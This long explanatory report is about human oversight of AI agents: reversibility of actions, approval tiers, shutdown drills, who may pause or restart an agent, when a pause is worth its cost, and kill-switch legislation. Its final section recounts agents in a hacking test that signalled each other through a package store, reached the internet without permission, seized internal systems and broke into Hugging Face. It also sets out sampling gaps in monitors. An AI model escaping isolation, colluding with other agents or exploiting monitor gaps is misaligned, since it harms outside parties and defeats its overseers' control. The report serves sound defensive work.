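Undoing a code change can make matters worse, as Knight Capital's attempted repair did, even though code changes seem easy to reverse. Deleting a backup causes no visible trouble until the original fails, and by then the retention period for the deleted backup may have ended.

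*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person or program responsible for the action must be able to restore that state without help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The company's backup of the customer table meets the first requirement and probably the second, but it does not help with the leak, because the export fails the third.

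Classifying actions is harder than these examples suggest. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that agents can call, of which 203 change something, and judged 115 of the 203 irreversible. When Sufi later reviewed 148 of the labels with AI help, only 75 of the new ratings matched, and 67 put the tool in a less reversible class. Some of the disagreement was over who could carry out the recovery and whether an outsider might have seen the result, neither of which can be determined from a tool's name. Companies should therefore classify actions in their own setting rather than copy a general list.

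### Restoring a state and compensating for an effect

Restoring puts back a saved state, while compensating takes a new action to offset the old one, as when a supplier refunds a payment. A refund leaves two transactions in the accounts, and the company may have missed another bill before the refund arrived. *POLAR* (2026) describes earlier systems that plan a compensating action for each step of an agent's work and run those actions in reverse order if the work fails. The idea goes back to database research from 1987.

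Restoring a saved state can destroy other people's work. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file and a colleague then changed another paragraph. Restoring the saved file removed both changes every time. Merging the versions kept the colleague's change, but if both had edited the same line, the software had to leave the conflict unresolved. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row somebody had since added. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a check against the original state would have passed.

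The company can also restore the agent's memory to an earlier point, but this does not reverse what the agent has done outside it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates what an agent knows from the changes it has made to its environment. Restoring only the agent's knowledge can cause new harm. If an agent pays a supplier and the company then restores its memory to a point before the payment, the agent may pay again. Khan found a related fault in one framework, which repeated earlier actions when an agent resumed after a pause. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any form of rollback, and that even fewer offered a way to undo outside effects.

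### Review before or after the action

A company can safely let an agent act first and review the action later if it is likely to notice a mistake in time to undo it at an acceptable cost. If a storage service keeps deleted backups for 14 days and reviewers read the agent's transcripts every week, they should find a wrongful deletion in time. If the service keeps deleted backups for only three days, somebody should approve each deletion first. The company could instead extend the retention period, which may well cost less than the approvals.

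Waghmare and Sufi suggest a default rule for each class of action:

| Class of action | Suggested rule |
|---|---|
| Changes nothing | The agent acts freely |
| Exact restoration is possible | The agent acts, then notifies somebody |
| A known remedy exists at a limited cost | The agent asks, or stays within a pre-approved budget |
| Recovery needs a person or an outside process, or has no clear limit | The agent asks every time |
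| Irreversible | The agent never acts on its own |

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* has a simpler scheme with three tiers, which takes into account an action's impact as well as its reversibility. Impact has to count because a reversible action can still do harm. An agent that switches off a hospital's booking system can switch it on again an hour later, but some patients may have gone without an urgent appointment.

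Rules like these can generate far more requests than people can answer. Waghmare and Sufi applied theirs to recordings of one AI model doing simulated office and customer-service tasks. In 1,209 harmless runs, the rules would have required approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. At that rate, the company with a million runs a day would receive about 1.6 million requests. Even if each took only ten seconds to answer, they would fill almost 550 eight-hour shifts a day. Many real tasks probably need fewer approvals than these tests, but the company still has to reduce the number of actions that need approval.

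Saving the earlier state removed only one of the 1,904 requests in this test, because few actions qualified. A list of approved destinations seems more promising. Once the agent has read data, Waghmare and Sufi's software treats any tool that can send data outside as irreversible, unless every destination is on such a list. If the company listed its regular suppliers, it could let routine transfers through and still hold the 02:10 export.

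A company can also delay an action's effect to allow time to cancel it. If the gateway held outgoing files for half an hour, the deputy could cancel the export at 02:18 before any records were lost. But if the gateway then released files automatically, they would go out even if nobody had approved them. The delay therefore suits ordinary documents, but a bulk export of customer data should wait until somebody approves it.

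### The 02:10 export, minute by minute

In the example, no approval rule covered the export, so the deputy could only limit the loss.

| Time | What happens | Share of the table sent |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | The export starts, and the software pages the first analyst | 0% |
| 02:13 | The software reassigns the alert to the deputy | 15% |
| 02:15 | The deputy acknowledges it | 25% |
| 02:18 | The deputy revokes the agent's credentials and closes its open database session | 40% |
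| 02:19 | The deputy blocks the outside address at the gateway | 40% |
| 02:21 | The deputy cancels a retry that the job scheduler had set for 02:25 | 40% |
| 02:24 | The deputy finds no open session, outgoing traffic or pending job | 40% |

Closing the session matters because many databases check credentials only at login. If the deputy had revoked the credentials and left the connection open, the export could have continued until 02:30. Revoking the credentials might not have prevented the retry either. If the scheduler issued fresh credentials for each attempt, it would have started the export again at 02:25, while the deputy believed the incident was over. Blocking the address guards against another agent or account sending data there.

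None of these steps recovers the 40%, but the company can still make some of the data less useful. A password loses most of its value once the customer changes it, and a bank can replace a card number, but nobody can replace a medical history. The company should therefore find out which fields the records contained as well as how many got out.

### Stand-down drills

A company should be able to test its shutdown before a real leak. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes a "stand-down drill", which checks that, after an order to stop, an agent has lost access to systems and is no longer doing anything. The drill has to check both because an agent without access may still be running and find another way in, and an idle agent with working credentials can start again.

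Homeland Security Newswire says agents must be tested as a group, citing the July attack on Hugging Face, in which agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged messages and files. If one agent has passed its task to another, stopping the first is little evidence that the task has stopped.

For the maintenance agent, the company could run the drill on a copy of its systems filled with invented customer records. Several agents start an export, delegate part of it to a subagent, queue a retry and schedule another job for an hour later. Someone then orders them to stop. The organisers try every credential the agents held, search for running programs and pending jobs, and watch the server receiving the export. They need to watch for more than an hour to catch the scheduled job. They should also include a task that starts when an agent falls silent, as in Lu's example.

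Lu recommends an independent verifier that collects its own evidence instead of relying on the shutdown software's report. Zhu and Wang's protocol allows the result "indeterminate" when nobody can establish whether the work has stopped. For example, an outside provider might confirm that it received a cancellation but not show whether it dropped the job. The company should not count an indeterminate result as a pass, however long it goes without a problem.

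The drill should cover the restart too. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It calls on them to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, this includes checking that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work. Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* reports that the agencies also advise rebuilding affected systems from verified copies and looking for anything the agent left behind to regain access.

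### Measuring time to containment

*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, calls the response time described earlier "time-to-contain". Drills are a good way to measure it because the organisers know exactly when the incident began. After a real incident, the company has to reconstruct the start time from its logs. It should not use the time of the alert instead, because if a monitor raised the alert half an hour late, that half hour would not be counted.

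The company also needs to define when an agent counts as stopped. In the 02:10 case, the data stopped leaving after eight minutes, but the deputy could confirm only after 14 minutes that nothing else was running. The company should record both times. The first determines how many records it loses, and the six-minute gap between them shows how long it was relying on an unconfirmed stop.

Dehghantanha recommends reporting the median and the slowest results from controlled drills. Suppose a company runs 20 drills with a median of five minutes, but two take more than twenty because the analyst cannot find the right account. In a real incident, the company would lose a quarter of the customer table with the median delay and all of it with either of the two longest. If the agents never stop in some drills, the company should count those drills as slower than all the others rather than exclude them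 for having no end time.

Dehghantanha also suggests periodic fire drills that set off a safe incident, such as an agent stuck in a loop, and measure how long the automatic kill switch takes. These drills are easy to repeat, but they don't measure the wait for a person, which took five of the eight minutes at 02:10. Some drills should therefore page the real night shift.

AWS recommends testing containment every quarter, which is reasonable for drills that wake people up but provides little statistical evidence that shutdown works reliably. If shutdown failed half the time, a company would still have about a 6% chance of passing all four drills in a year. To be 95% confident that fewer than one shutdown in twenty fails, it would need to pass 59 drills in a row, assuming that the drills are independent and resemble real incidents. The company can run that many automated drills on a test system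 in a few days, and then use the quarterly drills to focus on how people respond.

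## Who may suspend or change an agent, and when should they do it?

The deputy who stopped the 02:10 export needed formal authority, technical permission and practical freedom. Without any one of them, the export could have kept running. Formal authority is a rule that allows this person to suspend this agent. Technical permission is an account whose commands the database and the network will accept. Practical freedom means having the time to act and no reason to fear punishment for an honest mistake.

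Suppose the deputy had formal authority but an account that could only read the database. The deputy would have had to phone an administrator, and if that had taken ten minutes, 90% of the customer table would have been lost instead of 40%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns of a similar gap in approval systems, where a reviewer can record a rejection while the agent can still act. The rejection has to be connected to a mechanism that enforces it.

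In the opposite case, an engineer's administrator account could stop the export in seconds, but the company lets only the head of data operations suspend agents. A careful engineer will phone the head first, while a bolder one will stop the agent and may be disciplined, which would teach colleagues to wait for approval.

Practical freedom is the easiest of the three to overlook, because the policy and the access list can both look fine without it. If a deputy paused a payments agent over a false alarm last month and was criticized in front of the whole department, they will probably wait for more evidence before pausing an agent again.

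A company can check formal authority by reading its policy, and technical permission by asking each reviewer to pause a test agent from their own account. To check practical freedom, it has to look at how managers treated the last few people who stopped an agent by mistake. If nobody has ever stopped one by mistake, reviewers may be waiting too long, since most alerts are false and some mistaken pauses are expected. The earlier chain of probabilities included a 0.8 chance that the reviewer is allowed to act, which three independent conditions would produce if each held 93% of the time.

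### A delegation table

The company should decide in advance who may take each action and who has to agree to it. The table shows one possible arrangement for a medium-sized company whose agents run on a model it rents from a vendor.

| Decision | Who may make it | Whose agreement it needs | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause one agent | The reviewer on duty, or an engineer on the agent's team | Nobody's | The incident manager reviews the pause within an hour |
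| Restrict its tools or data | The reviewer on duty | Nobody's | The incident manager reviews the restriction within an hour |
| Pause every agent that uses one model | The incident manager, or the reviewer if the manager doesn't answer within five minutes | Nobody's | The manager tells a senior executive at once |
| Overrule a pause before the investigation ends | The incident manager | The head of security or the safety team | Both people record their reasons |
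| Restart the agent after the investigation | The alert owner | A second person from outside the agent's team | The agent returns with reduced access |
| Change its instructions, or retrain its model | The agent's team for instructions, the vendor for the model | The safety team, after tests | The restart rule applies |
| Retire the agent | Its business owner or the safety team | The head of risk, if those two disagree | The company withdraws every credential and keeps the logs |

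The agent's business owner cannot overrule a pause, because the interruption affects the owner immediately, while customers would bear much of the harm from a leak. But the owner usually knows best how much disruption the pause is causing, so the incident manager should ask the owner before deciding.

Retraining a model on further examples is a poor emergency measure because it takes time and may alter the model's behaviour on unrelated tasks. It can also make the original fault harder to study unless somebody keeps the old version. A reviewer on night duty should therefore have the authority to stop or restrict an agent, but not to retrain or rewrite it.

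After a restart, the company can return the agent's powers gradually. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends widening an agent's authority one step at a time within a defined class of action, without using evidence from one class to justify more authority in another. If the maintenance agent safely tidied old tables for a month, that would be a reason to let it tidy more of them, but not to let it resume exports.

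IT Brew raises the question of who may suspend an agent that is part of software a company buys, the vendor or the customer's chief information officer. Either should be able to, because each may see a danger that the other can't. Both should have to agree to restart it, and their contract should say so.

### One person to pause, two to restart

Under the rules in the table, one reviewer may pause an agent, but restarting it requires a second person. Restarts need the extra check because a mistaken one lets a harmful agent continue while people are reassured that someone has investigated it. A mistaken pause interrupts work only until somebody corrects it.

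Requiring two people to pause an agent would further delay the slowest part of the response. In the earlier chain, a person had a 0.6 probability of reviewing the alert in time, and the queue stopped 28% of harmful events. If a second person also had to respond, with the same independent probability of doing so in time, the queue would stop only 17%.

There is usually time for a second opinion before restarting an agent. If one reviewer wrongly clears a harmful agent 10% of the time and a second makes independent mistakes at the same rate, both will clear it only 1% of the time. Their mistakes probably won't be independent, since both read the same case file and the second may defer to the first. If the second reviewer catches only half of the first one's mistakes, the rate falls from 10% to 5%. A second review is still worthwhile at that rate, and the company can make it more effective by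 asking the second reviewer to open the underlying records before reading the first reviewer's conclusion.

Someone has to be available to give the second approval. If suspending the maintenance agent costs $2,000 an hour and the only other approver starts work at 09:00, a false alarm at 02:18 costs more than $13,000. Paying a second person to be on call may well be cheaper.

A time limit on pauses would reduce this problem, but the software must not restart the agent when the limit expires. It should page someone more senior instead. Otherwise, if a message went unanswered at six in the morning, the agent would go back to work on the database before anyone had examined it.

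Most pauses will be false alarms, which is the most common objection to giving one reviewer this power. The cost rule below explains when a pause is worth it anyway. Reviewers can also reduce the damage from a false alarm by pausing only part of the agent's work. At 02:10, for example, revoking access to the customer database would stop the export but let the agent finish tidying a test server.

A more serious objection is that stopping an agent can harm other services. For example, if an agent supplies a hospital's booking system, twenty other programs may fail when it stops. The reviewer of such an agent needs a button that switches to a tested fallback. If no fallback exists, the company may reasonably allow only the incident manager to stop the agent completely and let the reviewer only restrict it. The list of such agents should be short, and somebody outside the teams that run them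 should approve it, because nearly every team can find a reason to call its own agent essential.

The power to pause can also be abused. An employee might stop a rival team's agent before an important demonstration, or an attacker with a stolen reviewer's account might shut down an online shop. If alerts trigger automatic suspension, an attacker could stop an agent without an account by provoking enough of them. The company can log every pause under a named person's account and limit how many agents one account can stop in an hour without a second approval. It should also keep the power to pause separate from the power to read data or change the agent, so that a stolen account can do less. A determined insider could still cause an hour's disruption, but an insider who can overrule pauses without anyone else's approval could do much worse. Companies seem less likely to worry about the second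 insider because that person is usually a manager.

### When is a pause worth its cost?

During an investigation, the reviewer should pause the agent if

p × L > C

where p is the probability that the alert concerns real harm, L is the loss that a pause would avert, and C is the cost of pausing. In the example of a company with a million runs a day, 0.8% of alerts were true. If a pause would avert a loss of $500,000, its expected benefit is 0.008 × $500,000, or $4,000. A $1,000 pause is therefore justified and a $20,000 pause is not.

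L is only the part of the loss that the pause can still prevent. If 40% of the customer table has already gone, L covers the remaining 60%. If the agent is deleting files that have a good backup, L is roughly the cost of restoring them. If that cost is $500, an alert with a probability of 0.8% would justify spending only $4. Irreversible actions justify more pauses because much more of their damage counts towards L. L should also include harm to customers, even when the company won't have to pay for it.

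C depends partly on how long the investigation takes. At $2,000 an hour, the $1,000 pause lasts half an hour and the $20,000 pause lasts ten hours. Good case files shorten the investigation, so a company that has them can afford to pause its agents more often than one whose analysts spend hours looking for logs.

The reviewer also has to compare the full pause with milder measures. Suppose that requiring approval for exports costs $100 and would avert $400,000 of the possible loss, while a full pause costs $1,000 and would avert all $500,000. At a probability of 0.8%, the milder measure is slightly better, with a net benefit of $3,100 compared with $3,000 for the pause. At 5%, the pause is clearly better, with a net benefit of $24,000 compared with $19,900 for the milder measure.

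The company should work out in advance the probability at which pausing each agent becomes worthwhile, which is C ÷ L. Nobody can do this calculation reliably at 02:15. The values below are illustrative.

| Agent | Cost of a pause | Loss it would avert | Pause if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database maintenance, at night | $1,000 | $500,000 | 0.2% |
| Customer service, at a busy time | $20,000 | $500,000 | 4% |
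| Invoice filing | $200 | $2,000 | 10% |

The deputy then only has to judge whether the chance that the export is a real leak is higher than one in 500, which it surely is for a bulk transfer of customer records to an unfamiliar address.

#### Uncertain probabilities

The 0.8% figure is an average over all alerts, but the deputy also knows what kind of alert this is. If one in twenty past alerts about bulk exports to new addresses turned out to be real, the expected benefit of a pause is $25,000, which justifies even the $20,000 pause.

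Past counts are often small, which makes the rates estimated from them uncertain. The 0.8% came from eight true alerts in a day. If true alerts occur independently, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run average is roughly 3.5 to 16 a day, so the expected benefit could be anywhere from about $1,700 to $7,800. Both decisions in the example stay the same across this range, but a decision about a pause that costs $5,000 could change.

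A reviewer who is unsure of the probability of harm should apply the rule to the weighted average of the possibilities, which can differ a good deal from the most likely one. Suppose the reviewer is 90% confident that an agent is confused, in which case the chance of harm is 0.2%, and sees a 10% chance that an attacker controls it, in which case the chance of harm is 10%. The average is about 1.2%, which justifies a pause that costs $5,000, whereas the most likely figure of 0.2% would justify spending only $1,000.

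#### Losses too large to average out

The rule works well when a company faces many alerts and can absorb any single loss. It is less suitable when one loss would bankrupt the company or kill somebody. If a company ignores 100 alerts that each have a 0.8% probability of being real, the chance that at least one is real is 55%. For harm that severe, the company should list the actions that always lead to a pause, whatever the estimated cost. Listing an action amounts to treating L as extremely large. The list has to be short because a long one would bring back the false stops the rule is meant to limit. When pausing could also kill somebody, as with an agent that routes ambulances, the reviewer needs the fallback more than the rule.

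#### Repeated false stops

With a probability of 0.8%, one pause in 125 prevents real harm. At $1,000 each, 125 pauses cost $125,000 and avert a $500,000 loss. The company therefore saves $375,000, even though its staff see 124 unnecessary pauses for every one that prevents harm.

The tenth interruption in a week can do more harm than the first if customers leave or employees move their work to an agent that nobody monitors. C should include these effects, and the incident manager is better placed to estimate them than a reviewer who sees one alert at a time.

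A long series of false stops is also evidence about p. If the true rate were 0.8%, the chance of 500 pauses with no real case would be about 2%. A company with that record should probably lower its estimate or investigate whether its reviewers are missing real cases. It should change the rule for that type of alert rather than blame the reviewers who followed it, because blame would take away their practical freedom to act on the next alert.

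### Stopping a car factory and a trading algorithm

Toyota's car factories are the best-known example of giving junior staff the power to stop expensive work. Taiichi Ohno, who led the development of Toyota's production system, argued in his 1978 book about it that workers on a manual line should stop production themselves when they see something abnormal. On lines with an overhead cord, pulling the cord lights a signal and calls a team leader. The line stops when the car reaches a set point unless the two of them have fixed the problem by then.

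The assembly-line cord makes it easy to ask for help, and the line stops automatically if help doesn't solve the problem. An alert queue can copy both features. The delay before the line stops is harder to copy, because the acceptable delay depends on how much harm waiting would cause. A badly fitted door is no worse a minute later, but the export removes another 5% of the customer table every minute. The deputy should therefore stop the export before asking for help, while a decision about an agent that misfiles invoices can wait for the team leader.

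Algorithmic trading is closer to AI agents in speed. The European Union's RTS 6, a 2017 regulation that supplements the MiFID II law on financial markets, governs investment firms that trade by algorithm. Its rules on monitoring and stopping have applied since January 2018.

| Subject | What RTS 6 requires |
|---|---|
| Alerts | The monitoring system must raise real-time alerts within five seconds of the relevant event |
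| People | Both the trader in charge of the algorithm and an independent risk function must monitor trading in real time |
| Response | The firm must have a process for remedial action as soon as possible after an alert, including an orderly withdrawal from the market if necessary |
| Kill function | The firm must be able to cancel immediately any or all unexecuted orders at any or all trading venues |
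| Attribution | The firm must be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order |
| Access | Compliance staff must have the kill function themselves or be in direct contact at all times with somebody who has it |

The monitoring rule requires monitoring by both the person who knows the algorithm and somebody who does not answer to that person. Many companies with agents have not settled who should monitor them. RTS 6 also makes firms test their emergency contact channels periodically, including outside trading hours, so that people with enough authority can reach each other in time. Such rules could have helped Knight Capital in 2012, when its staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect.

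RTS 6 also sets a precedent for overruling a stop. When a firm's automatic checks block an order, the firm may still send it, but only temporarily, for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the exception and a designated individual must authorise it. This is similar to the two-person rule in the delegation table.

The kill function cancels only orders that nobody has yet accepted and leaves completed trades in place. A trading firm has the advantage that its orders go to exchanges through a small number of connections, in a standard format. An agent with a browser, an email account and a database login can act in many more ways, so a company that copies the rule first has to build the equivalent of those connections.

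### What the law requires of human oversight

The EU AI Act comes nearest to a general legal duty to give people this power, although only for high-risk systems and not before December 2027. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to oversight must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits and watch for anomalies
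- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state"

Under the last item, simply stopping an agent may not be enough. If the stop leaves half the company's files in one folder and half in another, the provider has arguably not met the requirement.

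Article 14 covers technical permission, and Article 26(2) covers formal authority. Besides competence, training and authority, Article 26(2) requires deployers to give the people in charge of oversight "the necessary support". The Act doesn't define "support", but the word might extend to practical freedom, for example by requiring enough staff on a night shift.

Neither article requires a second person for a restart, but Article 14 has a two-person rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. At least two competent people must separately verify an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. As in the delegation table, the rule requires a second person for the step that could do harm.

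The closest equivalent in the United States is voluntary. Under Manage 2.4 of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, organisations should have and apply mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use. They should also assign responsibilities for this and make sure that people understand them. Manage 2.4 is broader than Article 14 because it isn't limited to high-risk systems, but it has no deadline or penalty and doesn't specify which role is responsible. A company could use the delegation table above to meet it.

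### The kill-switch bills

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, members of Congress proposed laws about shutting down the most powerful AI systems. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. Lieu published a text of the bill dated 13 July (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026).

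The bill would apply to AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices. It would cover companies that offer these systems, or products built on them, to others and that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would have to revise both definitions every year. Covered companies would have to be able to stop a system from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down entirely.

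They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Outside structured testing, this includes:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down
- unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- a system concealing a capability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

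An alert that an agent had hidden something from a monitor could therefore start a 15-day deadline at a covered company. The last item is very broad. Read literally, it covers an agent that misreads a request and deletes the wrong files, because the agent is pursuing a goal that nobody intended.

After a covered incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take proportionate action, up to a shutdown, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model and its operating records, warn users where practicable and confirm its compliance, which the department would then verify. Penalties could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an order.

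Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes a power over any system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's published text is narrower in one respect, because it would allow an order only after a covered incident had happened, even if the system is dangerous. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), a rival bill, the Frontier Act, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk".

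The AI Kill Switch Act has much less detail on restarting and sets no end date for an order. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime, and the request would fail if the Secretary did not decide within five days. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days. The official who ordered the shutdown would therefore be the first to judge whether it was a mistake. Because a single order could interrupt many businesses, review by an independent official within a day or two would be a better safeguard.

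#### Would the bill have covered Hugging Face?

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) asks whether the bill would cover the breach that prompted it. The breach began in an internal evaluation and involved an unreleased OpenAI model, while the bill excludes structured testing and applies to systems offered to others. A regulator could argue that an attack on another company's live systems is no longer a test, and the bill defines red-teaming, one kind of testing, as taking place in a controlled environment. The wording allows either reading. Settling the point before the bill passes would be sensible, since developers run some of their least restricted agents in tests.

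#### Arguments for and against

Lieu argues that AI systems have moved from answering questions to taking actions, and that both the ability to stop them and the government's authority to order it should be clear before an emergency. Darren Guccione, who runs the security company Keeper Security, told ITPro for *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that a kill switch would set a minimum standard developers have to meet, but would not make AI secure by itself.

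In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, argues that companies would meet the government's minimum standard and stop there instead of competing on safety. He also thinks officials are more likely to misuse the government's emergency power than to end a cyberattack with it. He is probably right that a federal order would come too late for most attacks, since three government departments are unlikely to confer within minutes. But that is an objection to the emergency power, and it does little to weaken the case for making companies keep a working shutdown.

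The strongest practical objection to shutting down a model is the disruption it would cause. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that workflows could fail overnight if a model suddenly became unavailable. Guccione adds that smaller companies are more exposed because they are more likely to depend on a single model. Under the cost rule, if shutting down a widely used model cost $100 million a day and the probability of real harm were 0.8%, a one-day shutdown would have to avert a loss of more than $12.5 billion. Milder steps would be easier to justify, and the bill directs the department to consider them, including slowing a system, disabling one capability, or moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version.

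Others doubt that a shutdown is feasible. Jason Rebholz of the security company Evoke Security compared it, in an interview with IT Brew, to shutting down the internet globally. That comparison applies to AI as a whole, including copies of models on people's own machines, but it is less convincing against a requirement that a company be able to switch off a service it hosts. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has endorsed human-controlled kill switches for agents, while Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates called them "not enough" and asked for continuous automated monitoring, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'*. The two positions are compatible, since monitoring is of little use if nobody can stop an agent when a problem is found.

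#### The Senate proposal

Republican Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to include a kill switch, but would not let the government activate it. That limit reduces the risk of political abuse, but it leaves the decision to a company that loses revenue while its model is off and may bear only part of the harm if the model stays on.

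On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Senator Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul warned that an open-ended mandate could cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into prescription analysis. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. Paul's concern about scope is reasonable. The House bill largely addresses it with its cost and revenue thresholds, but a prescription service that relies on a covered model would still stop working if the model did.

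Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced an AI Emergency Button Act in the House on 24 September, according to ITPro, but there seem to be no reports of further Senate action on Kennedy's bill. Lieu's bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Broadband Breakfast reports that he wanted it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, after which its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Lieu would be in the leadership of a Democratic House in the next Congress, but Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) expects AI legislation to be hard to pass, partly because President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry.

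## What happened to detection and response in the incidents of 2026?

Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's staff had noticed related activity in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. The activity continued after the first two occasions and resumed within three days of the third. The companies' own reports allow at least a rough account of where detection or response failed in this incident and several others.

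### What developers disclose about review

After the breach, OpenAI published a rule for what its staff should do when a monitor flags an agent. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass possible problems to AI investigators, which examine the agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after this system finds concerning activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the flag is false.

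The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the agent to continue, which makes sense when the possible harm is severe. But the two stages can take up to an hour, counted from when the system flags the activity rather than when the agent acts. During the breach, agents were sharing working credentials with other agents 26 minutes after first obtaining internal data at Hugging Face. Paging three teams at once also leaves unclear which of them decides. In its technical report on the breach, published on 26 August, OpenAI promises to clarify who may pause an activity and who approves resuming it, and describes unfinished work on software that would end a test if nobody answers the page.

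Anthropic's disclosed arrangement is slower and depends on sampling. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's account of the company's report, lists how much internal traffic Anthropic's two monitors read after the fact.

| Internal traffic | Share sampled |
|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning from common agent harnesses | 100% |
| Output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% |
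| High-impact tool calls from common coding harnesses | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

According to ai.rud.is, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk all happened in the traffic it samples at a rate of 0.2%. If an agent's misconduct is visible in 100 separate outputs and Anthropic samples each one independently, the chance of catching at least one is about 18%. The chance reaches 50% at roughly 350 such outputs. The monitor for this traffic reads the prompt as well as the output, so one sample can also reveal earlier steps, but the monitor will probably miss a short incident.

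Researchers who specialise in AI control, the study of how to use models safely without trusting them, read the 50 or so transcripts that get human review each week. ai.rud.is gives no deadline for these reviews and doesn't mention whether the researchers may stop an agent themselves. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not extensively evaluated the stages in which software summarises flagged transcripts and people review them, so its figures can't show how many real problems those stages miss.

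METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risks of internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but its assessment period ended on 16 March, before most of the events below.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

The agents were taking part in tests of their hacking ability, mainly one called ExploitGym. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other. They could install software from an internal package store, which they also used to leave each other messages. The times below are in UTC and come from OpenAI, except for Hugging Face's action on 13 July.

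| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Exchanged messages during training runs and reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed both around 26 May |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of the package store | Responders investigated an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Responders discovered the takeover, shut the store down and rebuilt it |
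| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July | OpenAI had resumed its cyber tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | No further attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced the intrusion, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Took over parts of OpenAI's research systems | Responders received an alert at 12:03 and began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
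| 20–21 July | Responders had begun shutting them down | OpenAI connected the two incidents, told Hugging Face and then told the public |

OpenAI does not say which team noticed the activity in May or what that team did about it. The team noticed it more than six weeks before the breach, which left plenty of time to act. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

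On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert after detecting agents scanning the internal network, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test. They also found that agents were using the package store to exchange messages and to get into other parts of the network. Even so, the on-call staff advised against stopping the test.

OpenAI gives no reason for that advice. One plausible explanation is that a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so the alert looked like the benign triggers security analysts see every day. But the activity had spread beyond the test's target. Pausing a test also costs little compared with pausing a service that customers use. If a day's delay cost $50,000 and a breach would cost $10 million, the cost rule from the previous section would justify a pause if the probability of a breach were above 0.5%. These figures are invented, but it is hard to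 think of realistic ones that would favour continuing the test.

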